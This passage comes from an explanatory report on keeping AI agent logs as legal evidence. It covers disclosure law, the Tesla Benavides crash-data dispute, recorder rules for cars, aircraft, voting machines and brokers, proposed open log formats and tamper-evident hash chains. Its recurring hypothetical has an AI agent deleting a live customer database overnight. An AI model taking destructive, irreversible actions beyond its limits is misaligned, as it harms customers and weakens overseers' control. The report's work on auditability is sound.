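Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The defendant must then hand over the relevant evidence at its disposal, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to do so, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The claimant does not have to prove that the defendant meant to hide anything. The defendant can rebut the presumption,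 and the claimant may still have to prove that the defect caused the damage. Courts can also presume causation in some cases, such as when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely.

| | US Rule 37(e) | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the strongest presumption | Intent to deprive the other side of lost data | Failure to disclose relevant evidence after a court order |
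| What the court presumes | The lost data was unfavourable | The product was defective |
| Who can benefit | Any party to a federal civil case | People with a claim for injury, property damage or loss of private data |

The customer with the order database would probably get nothing under the directive, because it compensates only natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes. Someone whose AI assistant destroyed a private photo archive could claim compensation, at least for the cost of restoring the files.

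Article 9 also lets a court require a party to present its evidence in an easily accessible and easily understandable way, if the cost and effort are proportionate. This could help a claimant who receives a million lines of unexplained codes. But the developer would normally prepare the readable version, and could omit or play down details. The claimant's expert should also ask for the original log, with enough documentation to check the readable version against it.

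The directive has a gap when the evidence no longer exists. A defendant has to disclose only what is "at its disposal", and Article 9 sets no period for keeping logs. A developer that deleted a transcript on schedule, before anyone complained, could argue that it had disclosed everything it had. National courts will have to decide whether to accept this argument, perhaps using their own rules about destroyed evidence.

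### What a court cannot recover

Suppose the agent deleted the order database on 3 November, and the developer deletes its logs after 30 days. If the customer's lawyer writes to the developer on 20 November, the developer has to save the transcript. If the letter doesn't arrive until 10 December, the transcript will have been gone for a week, and the customer has no remedy under Rule 37(e) unless the developer had an earlier reason to expect a claim.

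Even a prompt court order can arrive too late. According to Scheindlin's 2004 opinion, a judge ordered the insurer UnumProvident on 27 December 2002 to preserve emails from six days, but nobody sent the order to IBM, which handled the insurer's backups, until 13 January. By then UnumProvident had overwritten 881 of the 1,498 tapes for the period. An AI developer may depend on several outside companies in the same way, and some of them delete files within hours.

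The law also gives a developer some reason to prefer short retention. If it deletes transcripts after a day under a policy adopted for ordinary business reasons, it will seldom have notice of a claim before the deletion. A developer that keeps them for a year has many more chances to break the duty to preserve them. Short retention can also hurt the developer, which may need the transcript to show that the hosting company put the live database on the deletion list. But the developer can weigh these risks in advance, and the customer has no part in the decision.

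Scheindlin's reasoning about large corporations suggests that a developer with millions of users does not have to keep every transcript just because it knows that somebody will sue it over something. The container resets that erased parts of the Hugging Face transcripts look like the kind of routine loss that courts excuse. OpenAI would have had a duty to prevent that loss only once it should have expected litigation.

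Rule 37(e) is even less useful when no record existed. It applies only when a party loses information, so it does not apply if the hosting company never turned on the recording of prompts and tool results.

Courts can sometimes order a party to start recording. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), film studios sued TorrentSpy, a search site that people used to find pirated films. The site did not store its visitors' requests, but they passed through its server's memory, and a federal court in California ordered it to start saving them. The court declined to penalise the site for failing to keep the data before the order. A similar order could make the hosting company record its agents' future sessions, but it could not recover what the agent read at 02:10.

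## What have cars, aircraft and other recorders shown about readable formats?

Long before AI agents existed, regulators had to decide who could read the recorders in cars and aircraft. An open format is a published specification that anyone may use to write software that reads a record correctly. A log is independently parseable if an outsider can read and interpret all of it without the developer's software, keys or explanations. The central record in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash, was neither open nor independently parseable, and the victims' lawyers needed a hacker to read it.

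### The crash in Key Largo

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car crossed an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

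The car then packed its camera video and other crash data into one file, which Tesla calls a snapshot, and sent it to the company. Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car marked its own copy for deletion. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* describes testimony that this was standard practice, and puts the crash at 9:14 p.m. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025) reports that the server had stored the file by 9:16 p.m. Florida time.

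According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla's software then normally unpacks the snapshot and distributes its files across the company's servers. Staff can find the files by searching for the identifier of either the car's Autopilot computer or the trip.

### Five years without the snapshot

The police asked for the data first. David Riso, a homicide investigator with the Florida Highway Patrol, testified that a Tesla lawyer told him he did not need a subpoena and dictated what to put in his letter. According to Electrek, Tesla sent him call logs and other data from the car's entertainment system, along with the owner's manual, but no snapshot.

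In June 2019, Riso took two computers from the wrecked car to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data for him and said it was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the car's copy of the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the victims' side, said that switching the computer on could start automatic processes, such as software updates, that put the snapshot at risk.

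Benavides Leon's sister sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued in 2022. Starting in May 2023, they asked for the crash data and an "augmented video", a reconstruction that Tesla makes from a snapshot to show what the car detected and how it responded. Tesla found video from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs. It found nothing under either identifier and concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot. At a hearing in March 2024, a magistrate judge told Tesla to produce any further call logs and augmented videos that existed, but the two sides could not agree on how to put his directive in writing. In May, Tesla said it had no more log data.

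Tesla's staff treated a missing index entry as proof that the record itself was missing. Outsiders could not check this because they had no way to search the servers and did not have the car's computers.

That changed in August 2024, when the plaintiffs obtained the computers from the Highway Patrol. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. A hacker known as greentheonly, who was advising the plaintiffs and had taken apart many such computers, objected that this could easily destroy evidence. The two sides eventually agreed on terms for an inspection that October. Greentheonly worked from an exact copy of the computer's memory and within minutes found the deleted data, along with the car's record that Tesla had received the snapshot.

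Electrek reports that the recovered data also included the snapshot's file name, its location on Tesla's server and a hash. An outsider could use these to request a particular file and check that the company had produced the right one. Electrek dates these discoveries to February and March 2025 and Tesla's admission to May, but the court's order of 14 April already describes both the recovery and the admission.

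The plaintiffs' experts made their own augmented video, which showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, that left 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. Tesla had also been late in producing some diagnostic logs, which the plaintiffs said showed that the car's radar had detected the SUV from more than 350 feet, or almost four seconds, away. An expert with only the video could therefore have concluded that the car had about half as much time to react as the radar data suggests.

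### A mistake, or a cover-up?

Tesla told the court that it had made a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent one. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, later called the company's handling of the data "clumsy". He told jurors that the snapshot helped Tesla because it showed McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs believed somebody at Tesla had found the snapshot and tried to delete it. They asked Judge Beth Bloom to decide the case against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective.

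Bloom refused because she found that Tesla had been negligent but saw too little evidence that it had withheld the data deliberately. She ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining the snapshot and the video. Three months later, the jury heard testimony from an Autopilot engineer that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy on the company's database. That makes an innocent explanation less likely, but it doesn't prove that anyone planned to hide the data. Whether or not there was such a plan, the plaintiffs would have received the same answer from Tesla until October 2024.

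The plaintiffs complained that Tesla had deliberately produced data in an "unsearchable and unusable format". The court had ordered Tesla to interpret the data on a memory card from the car and produce it "in usable format", and Tesla said it had complied. Tesla also said the magistrate judge's directive had covered a glossary for the logs. The two sides disagreed about which of the car's computers held the snapshot. Published documentation could have settled most of these disputes before the lawsuit.

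A similar complaint succeeded in another fatal crash case in October 2025, when a Florida state judge sanctioned Tesla for producing documents about vehicle testing late and in a format that made them "virtually useless to the plaintiffs" (Bolado, 2025, *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case*).

In August 2025, the *Benavides* jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that the dispute over the data had unfairly turned the jury against it. Bloom had ruled that Tesla's handling of the data could not justify punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs' lawyers argue that it showed Tesla knew Autopilot was defective. The motion quotes one of the plaintiffs' experts, who told the press she thought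 the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports the company, lists the case as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also filed a brief supporting Tesla, mainly about the punitive damages.

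The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls, so he could no longer extract the data from a newly crashed car. Those controls may protect drivers' privacy, but a family in the same position would now have to rely on Tesla's own search unless a rule guaranteed them access.

### The recorder that US law does cover

An event data recorder is a device or function in a car that saves a few seconds of measurements around a crash. The US vehicle safety regulation 49 CFR Part 563 does not require cars to have one, but if a manufacturer installs one in a passenger car or other light vehicle, it must record at least 15 data elements, including the car's speed, the accelerator, the brake, the driver's seat belt and the timing of the airbags.

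The regulation defines these elements precisely. For the speed shown to the driver, for example, it requires a range of 0 to 200 km/h, an accuracy of 1 km/h and steps of 1 km/h. The recorder generally saves an event when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. If an airbag deploys, the recorder must lock the data so that a later event cannot overwrite it. The data must also survive the government's crash tests and stay retrievable for at least ten days afterwards.

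The manufacturer must ensure, "by licensing agreement or other means", that a tool for retrieving the required data is on sale within 90 days of the vehicle's first sale. In 2004, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which wrote the regulation, had proposed making manufacturers provide enough technical information for other companies to build their own tools. The final rule of 2006 dropped that requirement, so the public knows what the recorder must store but not how each manufacturer encodes it.

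This arrangement would have helped Riso, who could have bought or borrowed a tool instead of visiting Tesla's service centre. But everyone may depend on the same translation. If the tool misread a field, experts for the injured person and the manufacturer could both repeat the error, and neither could check it against a public specification. The Driver Privacy Act of 2015 also restricts access. The data belongs to the vehicle's owner or lessee, and others generally need that person's consent or a court order, with exceptions for some government investigations, emergency care and research.

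NHTSA lengthened the required recording in December 2024, after Congress had told it to study how much time investigators needed. Recorders previously had to save five seconds of driving before a crash, with two readings per second. The amended rule requires 20 seconds with ten readings per second, with a deadline of September 2027 for most new vehicles. At McGee's speed, the change extends the required recording from about the last 450 feet before impact to about the last third of a mile.

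Neither version includes the date, the location, camera images or radar data. The required elements also don't show whether a driver-assistance system was on, what it detected or whether it warned the driver. Tesla argued that McGee's car did not brake automatically because his foot was on the accelerator. An event data recorder could help confirm the accelerator's position, but not whether Autopilot had detected the SUV.

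### How investigators read a flight recorder

An aircraft's flight data recorder stores far more, but its data can't be interpreted without documentation. In a common design, the recording is a stream of 12-bit numbers (0 to 4,095). A fixed pattern marks the start of each second, and a number's position after that pattern determines which measurement it represents. Suppose the number in position 23 is 1,000, and the documentation lists that position as airspeed in steps of a quarter of a knot. The aircraft was then flying at 250 knots. An investigator who assumed steps of a fifth of a knot would get 200 and might wrongly conclude that the aircraft was close to stalling.

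The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, therefore requires airlines to keep documents that explain the recording. These give the position of each measurement, the equation that converts it into ordinary units, and the calibration results. They must be detailed enough for accident investigators to convert the data themselves. Airlines must provide the documents to investigators but don't have to give them to the public. ICAO also recommends providing them electronically, and the industry has a standard format for this called Flight Recorder Electronic Documentation.

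The country that leads an aircraft investigation arranges for the flight recorders to be read. In the United States, the airline must preserve the recorders until the National Transportation Safety Board takes custody of them. The manufacturer and the airline usually send experts to help, but they do not choose which part of the recording the Board sees. In the Hugging Face investigation, by contrast, OpenAI chose which transcripts the researchers saw.

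Investigators need working software as well as documentation and legal access. After an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, Ethiopia looked abroad for a laboratory to read the recorders. Germany's accident investigation bureau declined because it did not have the software for such a new model. The French bureau read the recorders and passed the data to the Ethiopian investigators.

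Aircraft also carry a cockpit voice recorder, which is more like an AI transcript because it captures unrestricted speech. Because no equation can turn speech into a measurement, the Safety Board has a group of people who know the aircraft, the airline's procedures or the crew's voices listen to the recording and agree on a transcript. US law forbids the Board to publish the audio, but the Board releases the relevant parts of the transcript. Outsiders therefore have to trust what the group heard, though the group typically includes people from organisations with opposing interests, such as the airline and the pilots' union.

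### Voting machines and stockbrokers

Voting machines log events such as the polls opening, a ballot being rejected or an administrator signing in. NIST, the US standards institute, has published a common data format for these logs, with free schemas in two widely used text formats, XML and JSON. Each log identifies the device, its manufacturer and its software version. Each event has fields for an identifier, a type, a sequence number, a time and an outcome such as success or failure.

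NIST let voting machine manufacturers keep their own event codes rather than trying to list every possible event. A companion schema gives manufacturers a standard way to explain what each code means. Any programmer can write a parser for the common fields and use the manufacturer's explanations to interpret the rest. If those explanations are vague, the log will still be hard to understand. Federal guidelines adopted in 2021 require voting systems to support NIST's format, but they are voluntary unless a state makes them compulsory. Local election offices normally hold the logs, and state law determines whether the public can see them.

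Stockbrokers' records are too varied for a single schema, since they include emails, orders and account statements. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) instead regulates how a firm stores them and provides them to regulators. It sets retention periods, commonly three or six years. Since the SEC amended the rule in 2022, a firm can use either storage that nobody can overwrite or erase, or a system that logs every change and deletion, with its time and author, so that the original can be recreated.

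The firm must be able to produce a record both in a form that a person can read and in a "reasonably usable electronic format", which the SEC defines as one compatible with commonly used systems for reading electronic records. The firm must also give regulators the information they need to find and open its records. A definition like the SEC's would have helped in the *Benavides* case, but it would not have solved every problem, because a spreadsheet can open in ordinary software and still have a column of unexplained codes.

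Rule 17a-4 also guards against firms that refuse to cooperate. A senior officer or an outside company must promise the SEC in writing to provide the records if the firm does not, and must have independent access to them. An earlier version of the rule let firms put the file formats and source code in escrow with a third party, in case regulators needed them.

These protections apply only to records that enter the system. Between December 2021 and late 2024, the SEC imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on financial firms whose employees had discussed business on personal phones and messaging apps, outside the official archives.

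| Rule or format | What the maker or operator must publish or document | Who can read the data | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 563 (cars) | The regulation publishes the list of measurements; the encoding can stay secret | Anyone with the commercial tool and legal access | The car's owner, in the car |
| ICAO standards (aircraft) | Positions, conversion equations and calibration, for investigators only | Accident investigators with suitable software | The airline, then the investigators |
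| NIST format (voting machines) | NIST publishes the schema; the manufacturer explains its own codes | Anyone who can lawfully obtain the log | Election offices |
| Rule 17a-4 (stockbrokers) | No public schema; regulators get the information needed to open the records | Regulators, using common software | The firm or its storage company |

### What would work for an AI agent?

Suppose the hosting company's agent, which deleted a live order database at 02:10, had to keep a log under rules like these. Some of the log's fields could be defined as exactly as those in Part 563. A rule could specify the time to the millisecond and the time zone, the exact model version, the tool's name, and a standard set of outcomes such as "accepted", "refused" and "no answer". An investigator could then compare agents from different developers without learning a new vocabulary for each one.

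The agent's instructions and written reasoning do not fit that approach. Anyone can read "This database looks live", but the sentence has no unit or range and can't be calibrated. A format can require the recorder to save the exact words, their order, and who or what wrote them, but those records won't be enough to establish what the words show about the cause of the deletion. The Safety Board's method for voice recordings is more useful here than its method for flight data. The developer, the hosting company and the customer could each send an expert to read the disputed passages, and the experts could record their disagreements alongside an agreed account.

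An AI agent's tools can also change overnight, and an agent that writes its own programs can create a new tool in the middle of a session. By contrast, a car's list of signals is largely settled when it leaves the factory, and an airline can update its recorder documents when mechanics install new equipment. NIST's combination of fixed common fields and a dictionary for the manufacturer's codes can accommodate an agent's changing tools if the log identifies the dictionary version in use at the time and the developer keeps every old version. The formats designed for AI agents vary in how far they support this.

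Part 563 also depends on a physical signal that AI incidents lack. A crash produces a sudden change in speed, which triggers the recorder to save the relevant 20 seconds of data. The agent's software handled the deletion at 02:10 like any other successful command, and the customer may not have noticed it until morning. A memory saved months earlier could also have caused the deletion. An AI recorder therefore has to save everything as it happens, as a flight data recorder does, but keep the data for much longer than the 25 hours required in aircraft.

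The hardest feature to reproduce is a second copy outside the developer's control. The *Benavides* plaintiffs succeeded because the police had stored the wrecked car's computers for five years, beyond Tesla's control. An agent that runs in the cloud leaves no such hardware for someone else to keep. Rule 17a-4 offers a partial substitute, since an outside company with independent access could hand over the logs if the developer would not or could not. But the rule provides this access to regulators, and an injured customer would need a similar right. The ownership rule for car data might also help if it gave customers a claim to the records of sessions that affected them, although one session may contain several people's data.

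Regular testing would be the easiest practice to apply to AI logs. Governments crash cars to check that the recorders work, and ICAO's standards require airlines to inspect their recordings periodically. An outside tester could give an agent a scripted task with known tool calls and errors, wait a month, and ask the developer for the log using only the customer's name and the approximate time. A second tester who had not seen the script would decode the log using only the published documents and describe what the agent did. Such a test might have exposed the fault in Tesla's search, which failed to find a file that had been on the company's servers since two minutes after the crash.

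## What would an open format for AI logs have to specify?

An outsider can decode a log from published documents only if those documents answer every question that the outsider would otherwise ask the developer. Many developers already store logs as JSON, which any programmer can open, but JSON settles only where each field begins and ends. Suppose the hosting company's log has this entry for the deleted order database:

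```
{"time": "02:10:04", "id": 9007199254740993, "tool": "delete_db",
 "target": "orders", "idle": 90, "note": "unused since Aug...",
 "code": 17, "status": "approved"}
```

### What readable text leaves out

A logged time such as 02:10 would need a date and a time zone. In Berlin, 02:10 happened twice on 25 October 2026 because the clocks went back an hour. A specification would also have to state which moment the time refers to, which machine's clock supplied it, and how far that clock could be off.

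The identifier is easier to overlook. JSON sets no limit on the length of a number, but many programs, including most written in JavaScript, may round whole numbers above about nine quadrillion. Such a program would change the last digit of this identifier from 3 to 2. A search for the altered number in the database server's log would find either nothing or someone else's entry. A format can prevent this by requiring identifiers to be written as text. It should also state whether an identifier is unique everywhere or only within one session.

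The specification has to give the unit for each number. The hosting company told the agent to delete databases that nobody had used for 90 days, but if "idle" counts hours, someone used this one less than four days earlier. The specification also needs a truncation rule that requires the software to mark each cut, record the original length and give the location of the full text. Without that rule, a reader can't tell whether the model wrote the three dots at the end of the note or the logging software added them when it cut the text. Readers also need the list of codes in use that night to interpret code 17. The specification has to cover absent fields too, because a gap could mean that nothing happened, that the software didn't record the event, or that somebody removed the entry before handing over the log.

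Definitions also change over time. In version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's conventions, "gen_ai.provider.name" replaced "gen_ai.system", according to a history by the database company Greptime (2026). OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* tells the makers of existing software to keep producing the old fields by default and let users switch to the new ones. This avoids breaking customers' monitoring, but an investigator who searches six months of logs for only the new name will miss every record with the old one. Each record should therefore identify the version of the conventions it follows.

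### Two readings of "approved"

The customer's expert reads "status: approved" and concludes that an employee of the hosting company approved the deletion. The hosting company's expert concludes that an automatic check found the agent's password allowed deletions, and that no person was involved. Both are honest, and the record fits both readings. If an employee approved the deletion, the lawyers should find and question that person. If the check was automatic, they should ask why an agent could delete live data without human review. The model developer's expert might suggest a third meaning, that the database server accepted the command.

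The specification can remove the ambiguity by replacing "status" with four fields:

| Field | Permitted values | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| permission_result | allowed, refused, not_checked | The result of the check before the tool call |
| permission_source | A person's identifier, or a rule's name and version | Who or what gave or refused permission |
| permission_time | Date, time and offset from universal time | When the check finished |
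| execution_result | completed, failed, timed_out, unknown | The database server's answer; the software may write "completed" only after the server confirms the deletion |

The repaired entry might show that rule "cleanup-v3" allowed the deletion at 02:10:03 and that the server completed it. The experts would then agree that a rule had allowed the deletion, though they could still argue about whether the rule was reasonable. The new definitions don't explain old entries, so the company would have to find the version of the logging software that wrote them and publish what "approved" meant in that version.

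*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a published proposal, has a similar problem. It defines the outcome "success" as an action that completed as intended. But each record also has a phase, and in a record written before the action, "success" means only that the agent had permission to proceed. When a company erases a record's contents for privacy reasons, the replacement record also has the outcome "success". Readers can tell these cases apart by checking the other fields, but anyone who filters only by outcome could count a permission as a completed payment.

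The sample session in Sharif's draft shows how hard it is to get such details right. One record, supposedly written before a tool call, gives the call's duration as 145 milliseconds, which the software couldn't have known yet. Another, written after a payment, has a timestamp from when the payment started.

### A test of independent parseability

A developer could meet the definition of "independently parseable" on paper and still leave outsiders guessing. A practical test would have five parts:

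1. **Public schema.** Anyone can read and use it for free. It gives the meaning, unit and permitted values of each field, in every version.
2. **Reference reader.** This is an open-source program that displays a log without an account, a secret key or a connection to the developer.
3. **Sample files.** They include difficult cases, such as a tool that times out, a shortened document, two agents working at once and a session that crashes.
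4. **Conformance tests.** These check that logging software follows the rules and that readers reject or flag faulty files.
5. **Reconstruction by an outsider.** Someone who has never worked with the developer rebuilds an unfamiliar session from the log and the public documents.

Conformance tests catch mistakes that authors miss. Sharif's draft requires session identifiers in a standard form that uses only digits, hyphens and the letters a to f, but the identifier in its sample session starts with "sess-29mar", so a program that enforced the draft's rules would reject the sample.

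No automatic test would have caught "approved", because it is valid text. Asking outsiders to reconstruct a session would be more likely to catch it, especially if two of them work separately. The tester could give both the same 60 questions about a scripted session, such as which document the agent read before the deletion, who gave permission, and whether the second attempt succeeded. If their answers to a question differ, the specification is probably unclear on that point. Even if they make no mistakes on 60 questions, the true error rate could be as high as about 5%, so the tester should repeat the exercise with other sessions and whenever the format changes.

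A mistake in the reference reader would affect everyone who uses it, as with the commercial tools for car recorders, so a programmer who did not work on it should write a second reader. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, requires at least two independent implementations before a specification can reach the highest level of its standards process.

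### The formats available in 2026

OpenTelemetry's conventions are one candidate for an open format. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source program for testing models, writes a log of each test. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format for whole agent sessions. *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC, 2025) is a draft of ISO/IEC 24970, a planned international standard on AI system logging.

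| Format | Who writes it | Status in 2026 | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry | An open-source project with contributors from many companies | Still marked "Development" | Several monitoring products support it |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | Working software | The institute and other evaluators use it for tests |
| Birkholz and colleagues | Three individuals | Individual Internet-Draft, revised on 31 August | Other drafts build on it |
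| Sharif | One person, at the company CyberSecAI | Individual Internet-Draft, revised on 19 August | Sharif thanks independent implementers but doesn't name them |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | A committee of national standards bodies | Final draft by June | No finished standard to adopt yet |

The two Internet-Drafts are proposals, and the IETF has not adopted either as a standard. Anyone can submit such a draft. The "Standards Track" label on the first page of both is only the status their authors hope for. A draft is valid for at most six months, and readers should cite it only as "work in progress", according to the standard notice in Sharif's draft. In slides for an IETF meeting, Birkholz and colleagues noted that no IETF standard existed for records of this kind. Even if a company advertises compliance with one of these drafts, the draft's authors can still change or abandon it.

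**OpenTelemetry** has fields for the model, provider, agent, tool calls and token counts, among others. Since version 1.37 it has added fields for retrieved documents and for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of linking models to outside software. Wang (2026), writing for the software company TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June and had made no official release there by 21 August. In Wang's view, a shared vocabulary already saves translation work, but users need to track which version they have. The larger gap for an investigator is that OpenTelemetry still leaves out prompts and outputs by default.

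Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing models, probably comes closest to meeting this standard. Its logs contain the test's settings, the messages, the model's outputs, the scores and events such as tool calls. The institute publishes a schema, code for reading the logs and a program for viewing them. The default file is compressed and unreadable in a text editor, but free tools convert it to JSON. Readers still need definitions of the terms in the logs. For example, the status "success" means that the test ran to the end, even if the model failed every task. The format's main limitation is that it organises records by test and test question, which doesn't suit a customer-service agent that works for months.

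Birkholz and colleagues divide a session into messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events. Their format can hold the full text of each, so an outsider could in principle rebuild a session from it. The required fields include a session identifier, the model and its provider, but an entry's time and the identifier that links a tool call to its result are optional. A valid record could therefore contain two deletions and two results, one of them an error, and a reader could not tell which deletion failed. The status of a tool result can be any text, so a record that gives it as "approved" would still be valid.

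The first version of the Birkholz draft also described numerical times as seconds in one passage and milliseconds in another. The August version uses milliseconds in both. A program that read seconds as milliseconds would date the deletion to 21 January 1970, 56 years too early. An investigator would notice an error that large, but might not notice a one-hour error before trial.

**Sharif** sets stricter rules on points that Birkholz and colleagues leave open. Every record has twelve mandatory fields, and the draft lists seven types of action, five outcomes and nine standard reasons for refusing an action. Companies must synchronise their clocks and raise an alert if one drifts by more than 100 milliseconds. But the draft forbids storing raw inputs and outputs in the log, which holds only their hashes. An investigator could learn from the log that an agent called a deletion tool at 02:10,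 but not which database it named in the call. Nobody can rebuild the session without the originals, which companies may keep in a separate system.

Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source format with a similar limitation. It keeps hashes and redacted summaries of what an agent sent to its tools. Its author, Brian Kuan, controls the format but encourages others to copy it. The software can import OpenTelemetry records. Kuan says most of its users are still engineers and security researchers trying it out.

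**ISO/IEC 24970** would standardise the documentation more than the data. In the 2025 draft, a log entry typically contains a time, source, event code, content and severity level. A company's technical documentation must specify its log data structures, justify the accuracy of its timestamps and describe what happens when the log runs out of memory. This documentation would have filled several gaps in the hosting company's entry, but the clause does not require the company to publish it. An annex gives an example of an information model, which describes the kinds of data in a log and how they relate. The annex is "informative", meaning not binding, so a company can follow the standard and still use its own incompatible format. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that neither this standard nor its European companion was final in June.

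A usable format could take its structure from Birkholz and colleagues, its fixed lists of actions and outcomes from Sharif, and its documentation requirements from ISO/IEC. It could also split Sharif's "success" outcome into separate outcomes.

### Reasoning that outsiders cannot read

Some developers encrypt their models' reasoning or supply only a summary of it. A format can't make the hidden text readable, but it can require the log to show what is missing. Birkholz and colleagues provide a field for encrypted reasoning and let the ordinary text field stay empty when only the encrypted version is available. They acknowledge that an audit then depends on the provider's cooperation. Their format has no separate field for a summary, so a program might put one in the reasoning field, and an expert could mistake it for the model's own words.

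A better rule would require the log to label each block as original, summarised, encrypted, withheld or not recorded. The log should also identify the model that wrote each summary, and who holds the key to any encrypted text and how long they will keep it. A count of reasoning tokens would also help investigators see how much is missing. If the model used 3,000 tokens of reasoning and the log has a 40-word summary, most of the reasoning is not in the log. OpenTelemetry provides for such a count, as do Birkholz and colleagues.

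### Images and audio

JSON can't store an image's bytes directly. Software either converts them to text, which makes them about a third larger, or saves the image in a separate file and records the file's name and hash in the log. If a company deletes the images after 30 days but keeps the log for a year, an investigator may find only the names and hashes.

The logged image also has to be the one the model received. Suppose an agent works on a screen 2,560 pixels wide and 1,600 high, and the scaffold shrinks each screenshot to half that width and height. The agent clicks at position (640, 400). This is the centre of the smaller image, but on the original screen it is a quarter of the way across and down, perhaps over a different button. The format has to specify which image the coordinates refer to.

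When a customer interrupts a voice agent, the log should contain the agent's whole sentence and the moment when playback stopped. The agent may have generated "I'll delete the test databases, but I need you to confirm the list first", while the customer heard only the first half. If another model transcribed the customer's speech, the log should name that model, and the company should keep the recording in case the transcript is wrong.

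OpenTelemetry version 1.38 added a schema for messages with images and other media, according to Greptime. Birkholz and colleagues allow any content in a message but set no rules for media. The ISO/IEC draft gives screenshots as an example of free-form entries.

### Exporting without losing the original

A developer can meet an open-format rule by keeping its internal format, known as the native format, and exporting a copy in the open one. The conversion could drop a field, round a time or merge two events, and nobody outside the company could tell. Birkholz and colleagues therefore record the name and version of the converting tool, since a new version may translate the same session differently. They also leave room for native fields that have no equivalent in the open format.

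The developer should keep the original bytes as its software first stored them, because just opening a JSON file and saving it again can alter the spacing or the order of the fields, which changes the hash. Each exported entry should point to its place in the original file, so that an expert who doubts the entry can look up the original. A separate list should show what the converter left out or altered. Sharif applies the same principle to spreadsheets, which companies may export for convenience but must not treat as the authoritative record.

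Original bytes are of little use if outsiders need a hacker to decode them, as in the *Benavides* case. A developer that exports its logs should publish either a description of the native format or the converter's source code, so that an expert can repeat the conversion and compare the results.

A developer can also remove private details from an exported log without destroying evidence. Another draft submitted to the IETF would place the Birkholz record inside vCon, a format for recorded conversations that also covers the participants and their consent. Slides on this proposal describe removing one reasoning entry that contains personal data while keeping the rest of the session. The developer should make such cuts only in the exported copy and mark each one, so that a judge can compare the copy with the original if the customer objects.

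## How can an outsider check that a log has not been altered?

Even if a copy of a log matches the original, someone may have altered the original before it was copied. Suppose the developer's transcript showed that the model received a list with the word "live" beside "orders" just before the agent deleted the order database. If an employee removes that word before the lawyers ask for the file, the customer needs earlier evidence, which the developer could not also have altered, to show the change.

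An outsider can check the log against a commitment, which is a published hash that fixes what the log contained at a given time without revealing it. Cryptographers have worked on logs of this kind since the 1990s, and AI researchers are now adapting their methods to agents.

### Hash chains

A hash chain ties each record to all the records before it. The logging software computes

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ xᵢ)

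Here xᵢ is record i, H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and c₀ is a fixed starting value. If the list of databases is record 6, removing "live" changes c₆, which changes c₇ and every later value. Anyone with the log and a copy of the latest value made before the change can recompute the chain and find the mismatch.

The check is only as reliable as that earlier copy. A developer who holds the whole chain can edit record 6, recompute everything after it and present a log that is still internally consistent. A laptop can do this for a million short records in about a second. The developer can also cut records off the end, because the first part of a valid chain is also a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening the genetic designs that AI agents produce, reports that whoever controls its audit log and the checking program can rewrite or shorten the log unnoticed,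 unless an outsider holds the latest hash and the number of entries.

Adding a secret key stops anyone without the key from recomputing the chain. A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that only someone with the key can compute. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes a log that chains its records with these codes. In 500 trials on logs of ten entries, the researchers changed, deleted or reordered entries or forged the codes, and their checks caught every attempt. However, the simulated tamperer did not have the key, and a developer normally has the keys to its own log. The result is therefore little evidence that a customer could detect tampering by the developer.

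### Destroying old keys

An intruder who takes over a machine gets the key it is currently using. With forward security, the intruder cannot use that key to forge earlier records. Bellare and Yee (2001), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, formally defined this property and applied it to access logs on machines that intruders might break into.

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, designed a log that works this way. The logging machine starts with a key, A₀, and a trusted machine elsewhere keeps a copy. For each record j, the logging machine computes a tag from the current chain value and then derives the next key:

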